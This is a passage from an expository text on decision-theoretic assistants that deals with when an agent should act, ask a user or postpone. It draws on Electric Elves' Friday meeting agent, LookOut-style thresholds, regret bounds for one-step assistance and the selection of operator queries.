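The rewards expressed the four parts of the model as numbers. The agent gained reward if the meeting took place, and more if the user attended. It lost reward for keeping the others waiting and for rescheduling, with larger losses for bigger meetings and longer delays. It also lost reward for contacting the user, and more for a message to a mobile phone than for a dialog box on the workstation. In the model, any reply from the user was correct.

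The agent finds the policy by working backwards from the later states. The earlier example can show how this works if the agent reconsiders once a minute. In any minute, the user replies with a probability of 18%. Four minutes after the meeting was due to start, another minute of waiting adds 0.09 to the wait cost and is worth 0.583 overall, less than the 0.6 from acting. So the agent should act. Knowing this, it can calculate the value of waiting at three minutes, then at two, and so on:

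| Minutes after the start | Act now | Wait another minute | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.583 | Act |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.603 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.625 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.663 | Wait |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.714 | Wait |

These values leave out any utility already lost to waiting, since no later choice can recover it. The value at the start is slightly lower than the 0.725 calculated earlier because this version counts a whole minute of waiting even when the reply comes halfway through it.

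In this case, an agent that looked only one minute ahead would also wait until the fourth minute and then act, so planning doesn't help. It does help if the agent can postpone the meeting. Suppose a delay of 15 minutes lowers utility by 0.1, and waiting doesn't lower it further until the new starting time. There is a 95% chance that the user replies during those 15 minutes. If not, the agent faces the original choice again and can wait another four minutes before acting. Postponing at the original starting time is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.725 − 0.1, or 0.886. But an agent that looked only one minute ahead would never postpone, because one extra minute of waiting without a penalty is worth about 0.07, which is less than the 0.1 lost by postponing.

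Planning also discourages repeated short delays if the rewards include a penalty for the nuisance. If each delay lowered utility by 0.1 whatever its length, 50 delays would lower it by 5, five times the value of a perfect decision. In Friday's rewards, the penalty depended on how many times the agent had already rescheduled the meeting. A fourth delay carried an infinite penalty, so the policy could never include one.

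Chalupsky and colleagues describe one policy that the system produced. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. If the user is still missing when the meeting should start, Friday waits. Five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes without asking. The earlier version would have acted at the starting time, when its five minutes ran out, and might have cancelled the meeting. The new policy waits ten minutes before acting on its own, and its first such action is a delay, which people can tolerate fairly easily if it turns out to be wrong.

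The designers had to choose the weights of the rewards, much as a LookOut user had to choose utilities. Scerri and colleagues varied the weights one at a time and counted how many states led to each action. Small changes near the chosen values had little effect on the policy, but elsewhere the policy sometimes changed abruptly. Friday asked most often when the cost of rescheduling was medium, because it could safely reschedule without asking when the cost was low and safely rule out rescheduling when the cost was high. Similarly, a question is most valuable to LookOut when the probability that the user wants help is intermediate.

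### Rules that override the utilities

Few users could describe their preferences as rewards and transition probabilities, so the researchers gave them a simpler way to control Friday. Users could fill in an on-screen form to forbid or require certain states and actions. Some prohibited their agents from moving any meeting to lunchtime. Users who always answered questions in the office could forbid Friday to decide alone if they were there at the time of a meeting.

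These constraints took priority over expected utility. The agent first looked for policies that could never break a prohibition, then narrowed these to the ones that met as many requirements as possible. From the remaining policies, it chose the one with the highest expected utility. If the user's prohibitions rule out every action in some state, the agent must avoid any action that might lead there, even many steps earlier. When the constraints contradict each other, the calculation detects the conflict and the agent can tell the user.

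Ten constraints collected from all the users ruled out 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the meeting model and cut the time to calculate a policy by 28%. No single user had supplied all ten, and even together they left Friday with an average of about 2.5 permitted actions in each remaining state. Friday therefore still had to choose most actions by calculating expected utility.

A prohibition is easier to state than a utility, and it protects the user even if the designer has chosen the rewards badly. But it applies no matter how much harm it causes in a particular case. If a user never allowed Friday to decide alone, the system would behave like its first version, in which the others waited in the meeting room for an answer that did not come.

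### Seven months of meetings

Ten researchers used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Some people had fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250, so a few users account for many of the meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, including regular meetings that did not happen because someone was travelling. Friday usually made at least half of these changes without the user's involvement.

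Group members sent very few emails to announce delays during this period because the agents did it for them. They also came to depend on the lunch service so much that the owner of a local Subway restaurant wondered about marketing to computers. This regular use began only after the MDP replaced the decision trees, which suggests that people found the new version more reliable.

After Scerri and colleagues introduced the MDP, the agents never repeated any of the four failures, which the team considers the strongest evidence for its approach. The remaining mistakes were typically minor, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. The researchers add that users' feedback was too subjective to establish whether the agents' decisions were the best possible.

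The group did not run a controlled comparison of the two versions, and it gives no failure rate for the decision trees. If a serious failure happened once in every 230 meetings, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 700, so the record suggests that such failures had become rare but does not show that they had disappeared. The researchers also built the system, used it and judged the results themselves, and they may have been more patient with it than other office workers would be.

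The new version also differed from the old one in several ways, not all of which involved planning. Its rewards made a fourth delay impossible, so no meeting could be delayed 50 times again, but a simple limit of three delays would have had the same effect. To avoid wrongly cancelling another meeting with the director, Friday needed a large penalty for wrong cancellations, which an agent making a single decision can also apply. The other two failures, in which the user had not answered in time, are the best argument for planning, because Friday could now postpone the meeting, wait for more information or ask again. A fairer test would have compared the MDP with an agent that used the same utilities and limit on delays but chose only one step at a time.

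The model left out some problems. Friday's rewards included the time people lost by waiting, but not the discomfort of being watched. Users disliked having their location posted continually on a web page, and a few began to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), in a retrospective also called *Electric Elves*, list privacy and social norms in the office among the project's main lessons.

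The model also treated each decision in isolation. Scerri and colleagues point out that when an agent hands many decisions to the same user at once, the user is less likely to answer any of them promptly. In the worked example, if other questions raise the user's average reply time from five minutes to ten, the best time limit falls from four minutes to two. The model also left out what other users' Friday agents were about to do. If a colleague's agent is going to postpone the meeting anyway, asking the user about it is a needless interruption.

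## When is a single decision enough?

The Electric Elves team built a planner, but in Scerri and colleagues' model no strategy is best in every situation. Sometimes the best strategy is a single decision, in which the agent either acts at once or hands the decision to the user and does not take it back. They give three lemmas about when an agent should take a decision back and when it should postpone a meeting to gain time.

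### Leaving the decision with the user

According to the first lemma, an agent that has asked the user should plan to take the decision back only if, at some moment, the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the benefit of the user's better judgement. If the user is equally likely to reply in any coming minute and the loss from waiting grows at a steady rate, the expected loss from further waiting is the same at every moment. So if the agent was right to ask, it is right to keep waiting, however long the user takes to reply.

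The previous section's example had a wait cost of 0.01t², which accelerates. The table compares it with a steady wait cost of 0.02t. The user's decision quality is still 1, the agent's is 0.6, and replies take five minutes on average:

| Strategy | Steady wait cost (0.02t) | Accelerating wait cost (0.01t²) |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ask, then act after 5 minutes | 0.79 | 0.72 |
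| Ask, then act after 10 minutes | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Both wait costs are 0.04 after two minutes, but after 20 minutes the steady cost is 0.4 and the accelerating cost is 4. With the steady cost, an agent that has waited 20 minutes without a reply still expects to wait another five minutes and lose another 0.10. The user's decision is better by 0.4, so the agent should keep waiting. The 0.4 it has already lost doesn't affect this choice, because the agent can't recover it.

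If waiting steadily reduced utility by more than 0.08 per minute, the agent should never ask. At 0.1 per minute, waiting for the user is worth 0.50 and acting at once is worth 0.60. Setting a time limit on the wait does no better than acting at once. When the chance of a reply and the loss per minute are both constant, the best choice is always either to act at once or to wait until the user replies, so the agent can decide once at the start without losing expected utility.

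LookOut's rule can handle a steady waiting cost if that cost is added to the cost of asking. In the calendar example, an average wait of five minutes at 0.02 per minute raises the asking cost from 0.1 to 0.2, and the thresholds become 0.333 and 0.778. Scerri and colleagues applied their own model to LookOut and found that it picks the same options as LookOut's rule when waiting does no harm. They conclude that Horvitz's approach would need modification where wait costs are not negligible, but when the cost is steady, raising the asking cost can be enough.

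The lemma's printed formula uses the reply probabilities from the moment of asking, but it gives this result only if it uses the probabilities given that no reply has come yet. The assumption of a constant chance of reply can also easily fail. Suppose there is an even chance from the start that the user has gone home and will never answer. After about five and a half minutes of silence, the probability that the user is still there has dropped to one in four, and the agent should act. A time limit is then useful even though the wait cost is steady.

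The second lemma is that postponement is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected wait cost by more than the disruption it causes. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes raises expected utility from 0.725 to 0.886 with the accelerating cost, but lowers it slightly with the steady cost, from 0.90 to 0.895, because the expected loss from waiting was only 0.10. Scerri and colleagues also found that postponing helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because users who answer quickly don't need the extra time and those who hardly ever answer won't use it.

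The third lemma shows that any number of postponements can be optimal in these plans, depending on reply times, the penalty for waiting and decision quality.

### What a single decision loses

Scerri and colleagues also calculated what several strategies would be worth for the meetings that Friday handled. They used estimated reply times and wait costs, so these are results from a model and not measurements of real meetings:

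| Meeting and user's location | Act at once | Ask and wait | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |
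| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 |

The units are arbitrary, so only differences between values matter. Acting at once is the better of the two single decisions in every row. For a small meeting with the user in the office, it scores 27.1 points lower than asking first and acting if no reply comes. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, it scores the same, because the penalty for waiting rises so fast and the user replies so slowly that the best time limit is practically zero.

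The enormous losses from waiting come from the assumption that the wait cost grows exponentially. In practice, people leave the meeting room long before waiting becomes 10¹⁷ times worse. The figures are reasonable grounds for concluding that Friday should not have waited indefinitely, but they are not realistic estimates of how bad that would have been.

In all six rows, asking and then acting is the best of the four strategies or within 0.15 points of it, although Scerri and colleagues emphasise that Friday needed different strategies in different situations. Adding a postponement raises the value by 0.15 points in one case and lowers it in the other five. Most of the benefit over a single decision therefore comes from one question with a suitable time limit. That limit has to change with the meeting and the user's location, because the calculations assume the best timing in each case.

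The simple model may undervalue postponement, however. In four of the six cases, Friday, following its actual policy, postponed the meeting twice before asking anything, so that it could learn more about where the user was. The model leaves out what an agent learns while it waits, so the table can't show how much those postponements were worth.

### Three lines of code

The same team found one decision for which it didn't need its planner. In the auctions for research speakers, an agent had to decide when to stop waiting for bids. If it closed the auction early, it might miss a better speaker, but waiting left the speaker less time to prepare. The human team leader could also step in and choose. The agent originally used an MDP for this decision, as it did for late arrivals.

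But one research meeting is much like the next, so the wait cost hardly changed, and bids came in at a fairly regular rate. Moving the meeting would have been too disruptive to consider. Scerri and colleagues therefore replaced the MDP with three lines of code that waited for input and then chose a speaker, and they tested the new version on the logs of three past auctions. The table gives the share of the available time that was left when each version closed the bidding:

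| Bids received | MDP | Three lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25% | 26% |
| 7 | 14% | 20% |
| 8 | 29% | 23% |

In a four-day auction, the largest difference, six percentage points, is just under six hours. The difference arose because the MDP reacted more to individual bids. Three auctions are a small test, but the result fits the model's prediction that an agent can reuse one strategy when its circumstances stay the same. The designer still has to find that strategy once. Scerri and colleagues add that the decision trees that failed for meetings might work acceptably in such an application, because a little training data could be enough to learn the one right strategy.

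To find out how often longer strategies help, the researchers generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, each with its own decision quality and reply rate. In about 70% of cases, the best strategy had more than one transfer of control. The length depended on how quickly the wait cost grew:

| Growth of the wait cost | Typical best strategy |
|---|---|
| Very slow | Hand the decision to the best decision-maker and wait |
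| Intermediate | Varies widely, often with several transfers and postponements |
| Fast | Give the best decision-maker a short time to answer, then act |

The 70% figure depends on the simulation's setup. The wait cost grew exponentially in every case, and such growth makes it worth taking a decision back. With steady costs, no deadline and no postponements, the situation would be the same at every moment, so a single transfer would always be the best strategy. The simulation therefore shows that longer strategies can help outside Electric Elves, but not that 70% of an assistant's decisions need them.

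Some outside evidence on slow replies comes from experiments by Goodrich and colleagues, which Scerri and colleagues reanalysed. Operators controlled robots remotely through four systems that gave the robot different amounts of autonomy. When the operator paid less attention, performance fell less with the more autonomous robots. The strategy model produces curves of the same general shape, although Scerri and colleagues compared only the shapes, not the numbers.

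### How many wrong offers can a one-step rule make?

The strategy model describes who should decide and when. Another approach is to bound how much an assistant can lose by always choosing the best next step. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studies an assistant that sees everything the user does but not the user's goal. It proves that finding the best policy for this assistant is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. There is probably no fast method that works in general.

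Fern and colleagues also assume that users are competent without help, that they recognise and accept helpful actions, and that unhelpful actions do them no harm. For example, a program might offer shortcuts while the user looks for a folder. The user takes a shortcut if it leads the right way, and otherwise ignores it and clicks as before. Fern and colleagues measure regret, which here is the number of ignored offers, because an assistant that knew the destination would only offer shortcuts that the user would take.

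The one-step rule discards every goal that the user's actions have ruled out, then offers the action that suits the largest share of the remaining probability. Each ignored offer removes at least half of that probability. If the offered action suited at least half, ignoring it rules out all of those goals. If it suited less than half, the action the user took instead also suits less than half, because the rule offered the action with the largest share. The user's action therefore rules out more than half.

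Because of this halving, the assistant can make at most log₂(1/q) wrong offers before it finds a goal that had probability q at the start. With 16 equally likely folders, that is four, no matter how long the session lasts. The average number of wrong offers is at most the entropy of the goals. If the user wants one folder half the time and the other 15 equally often, the entropy is 2.95 bits, so the assistant makes fewer than three wrong offers on average.

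Fern and colleagues prove several related results:

| Situation | Result for the one-step rule |
|---|---|
| The assistant knows how likely each goal is | Expected regret is at most the entropy of the goals |
| The assistant has the wrong probabilities | The limit rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assumed probabilities are from the true ones |
| The assistant treats all goals as equally likely | Regret is never more than log₂ of the number of goals |
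| For each goal, the user finds only one action acceptable in each situation | Expected reward is the highest possible, so planning adds nothing |

It is possible to construct a task in which every assistant, with or without a planner, makes an average of at least ½ log₂ n wrong offers, where n is the number of goals. With 16 goals, that is an average of at least two.

These strong guarantees don't apply directly to LookOut because they assume that a wrong offer is harmless. In the calendar example, an unwanted calendar would then be worth 0.9 to the user, the same as being left alone. The harm of a wrong action and the action threshold p* would both be zero, so the program should always act. The guarantees are about which help to offer when offering is harmless, but LookOut has to decide whether to offer help at all. They fit a shortcut beside a list of folders much better than a window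 that opens over the user's mail.

The assistant in the restricted model also can't ask questions. It learns by watching, and Fern and colleagues argue that a user's first few actions often reveal the goal. They tested related one-step methods for the general problem with people in two game-like environments, and also in a folder navigator. The assistants substantially reduced the users' work. Searching further ahead improved performance only slightly and required much more computation.

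*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a robot that chooses its action as if it will know the person's goal for certain after one more step. This assumption is usually too optimistic, but it is exactly right if the person and the robot can each work out, without consulting the other, the same unambiguous match between goals and actions. The person's next move then reveals the goal, so the robot loses nothing by not planning for uncertainty after that. If the match is ambiguous, the same assumption makes the robot undervalue questions, because it expects to learn the goal without asking.

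An assistant that chooses one step at a time can still protect the user from irreversible mistakes, provided that its calculation includes the goals each step would rule out and its probabilities are about right. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two assistants that infer a person's goal from instructions and actions. One takes the step with the lowest expected cost over all the likely goals, and the other pursues a goal picked at random in proportion to its probability. When the quickest plan for the most likely goal would have made another goal unreachable, the first assistant kept both within reach and the second was less safe. But in a problem where the inferred probabilities were wrong, the first assistant failed, while the second sometimes helped by luck.

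### One question at a time

A program can plan its actions far ahead and still choose its questions one at a time. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010) describes an agent that works out a complete policy for its task, then uses the value of information to decide what to ask a human operator. The agent values each question by the average improvement it brings to the whole policy.

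This method is optimal under two conditions. The agent can ask exactly one question in its current state, and it never changes its policy after receiving the answer. The researchers broke these conditions on purpose in two very small simulated tasks. In the larger one, an agent crossed a grid of nine squares without knowing exactly where its moves would take it. The table gives the average improvement from asking about those moves. The last column is for the question, or pair of questions, that turned out best over all the simulated grids:

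| Test | Random question | One-step rule | Best fixed choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 0.382 | 0.715 | 0.740 |
| One question, then an unexpected extra fact | 0.739 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Two questions | 0.640 | 1.17 | 1.25 |

The one-step rule remained close to the best fixed choice. When the agent instead asked two questions about the rewards on the squares, it did better than the best fixed pair, 2.31 against 2.13, because it could choose the second question after hearing the first answer. Calculating the best two-question plan was infeasible, so we don't know how much better a planner would have done. Also, none of the tasks resembled the two offices, where each answer is useless without the other.

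Cohn and colleagues found two weaknesses that matter more for an assistant. One is that the rule overestimates a question's value if the agent will receive other information later. In the smaller task, the rule calculated a gain of 0.0212, but the question added only 0.0121 when the agent went on to receive two other facts. With a penalty of 0.015 for asking, the agent would have asked the question at a net loss.

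The rule can also ask too early. With a simple addition, the agent checks whether every possible answer would lead to the same next action, and if so, takes that action and considers asking later. On the grid, this raised the average improvement from 0.715 to 0.869 for questions about moves, because the agent could wait to see which dangerous square it was near. It made no difference for questions about rewards. The check takes little computation and recovers some of the benefit of planning without a planner.

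Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, compared this value-based rule with one that asks wherever the agent is most uncertain about what the operator would do. Both rules choose one question at a time. The value-based rule is optimal for a single question, but neither is optimal for a series. They tested both rules on a grid of 441 squares, letting the agent ask up to five questions and varying how much it valued later rewards. The value-based rule did better at most settings, but at one setting the uncertainty-based rule was ahead by the fourth and fifth questions.

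The usual result occurred because the value-based rule took the agent's situation into account. It selected questions about squares near the start when only early rewards mattered, and about the area where the agent would end up when distant rewards mattered almost as much. The uncertainty-based rule did not consider the agent's situation, so some of its questions were about squares that made little difference.

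In a simulated driving task, the value-based rule lost its advantage when the agent had less than about three seconds to choose a question. The uncertainty-based rule then found better questions because it could assess each one about 200 times as fast. A hybrid that used the fast rule to rank 16 random questions and the value-based rule to choose among the best of them did at least as well as either rule at every time limit. A language-model assistant could similarly list candidate questions with little computation and calculate the value of information for only a few. In these experiments, though, a computed policy played the operator and always answered, so the results don't show how the rules would perform with people who ignore questions.

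When an answer will be delayed, the agent also has to decide what to do while it waits. In *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh point out that an optimal agent has to choose the question and its behaviour during the wait together. For example, an assistant that asks whether to accept an invitation for next week might keep the hour free until the reply comes. This makes the question more useful, since the answer is worth little if someone else has already taken the hour.

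### Five conditions for a single decision

These results suggest five conditions under which a designer can use LookOut's rule without a planner. The designer can check all five before building a planner.

For a single decision to be enough, the user should answer promptly, or silence should do little harm. A designer can estimate that harm by multiplying the average reply time by the loss per minute. If the loss is steady, the rule needs only a lower utility for asking, but if it accelerates, the program needs at least a time limit. Actions should also be reversible, meaning that the user notices a mistake in time and can undo it easily.

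The decisions should also be independent. Each answer should make sense without the others, and a question should not make the user noticeably slower or less willing to answer the next. Designers can check reply logs to see whether response rates fall as the number of daily questions rises. Friday's planner did not solve this problem.

Utilities and reply times are stable if the same values fit most cases, as they did in the speaker auction. Finally, the program should gain nothing by waiting. Waiting helps if the program will soon learn more with little loss of utility, or if no answer it could get now would change its next action.

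The table applies the conditions to three tasks:

| Condition | Calendar entry | Meeting about to start, user not answering | Permanent deletion of a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt answers, or harmless silence | Yes | No, others are waiting | Yes, if the file can stay |
| Reversible action | Yes | A delay mostly is, a cancellation may not be | No |
| Independent decisions | Mostly | No, it affects other people's plans | Not if other files or people depend on it |
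| Stable costs | Mostly | No, they rise faster as time passes | Usually |
| No gain from waiting | Yes, once the user has read the message | No, the user may walk in | Often not |

A calendar entry comes close to meeting all five conditions. LookOut left the user to save the appointment, so the user could close a wrong guess without changing the calendar. A single decision is still enough here, with two adjustments. The program should wait until the user has read the message, and it should lower the expected utility of asking because each question makes later ones more annoying.

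The unanswered meeting request does not meet most of the conditions. In the earlier example with the accelerating wait cost, a single decision is nearly 0.29 worse than postponing the meeting first. If the meeting is three days away, however, nobody is waiting yet, so the program can ask, leave the question open and ask again the next day. It needs a plan only as the meeting approaches.

A permanent deletion is harder to classify. Suppose deleting an unwanted file gains 0.6, as a right action does in the calendar example, but deleting a wanted one loses 60. If asking lowers utility by 0.1, LookOut's upper threshold is 0.998, so the program should delete without asking only if it would be wrong less than once in 600 times. To be reasonably confident of that, a designer would need about 1,800 similar cases without an error. Few assistants will have such a record, so the practical rule is to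 ask every time and keep the file if the user doesn't reply. That is still a single decision, and it is enough as long as keeping the file does no harm.

A single decision stops being enough when the program could wait. Suppose the goal probability is 0.995 and the file belongs to a project that ends on Friday, after which it will be obvious whether anyone still needs the file. Deleting it now gains 0.297 on average, and asking gains 0.497. If the delay loses only 0.05, waiting until Friday gains 0.547. Under LookOut's rule, the program would ask, because the rule doesn't include waiting as an option.

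The designer can also change the action so that the program moves the file to a folder that empties after 30 days, which gives the user time to get it back. Suppose that after a mistaken removal, the user notices in time in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.9, and in the remaining case loses 60. The average harm then falls from 60 to about 1.5, and the upper threshold falls from 0.998 to 0.933. A designer can check that the program meets the lower threshold with a few dozen cases instead of 1,800.
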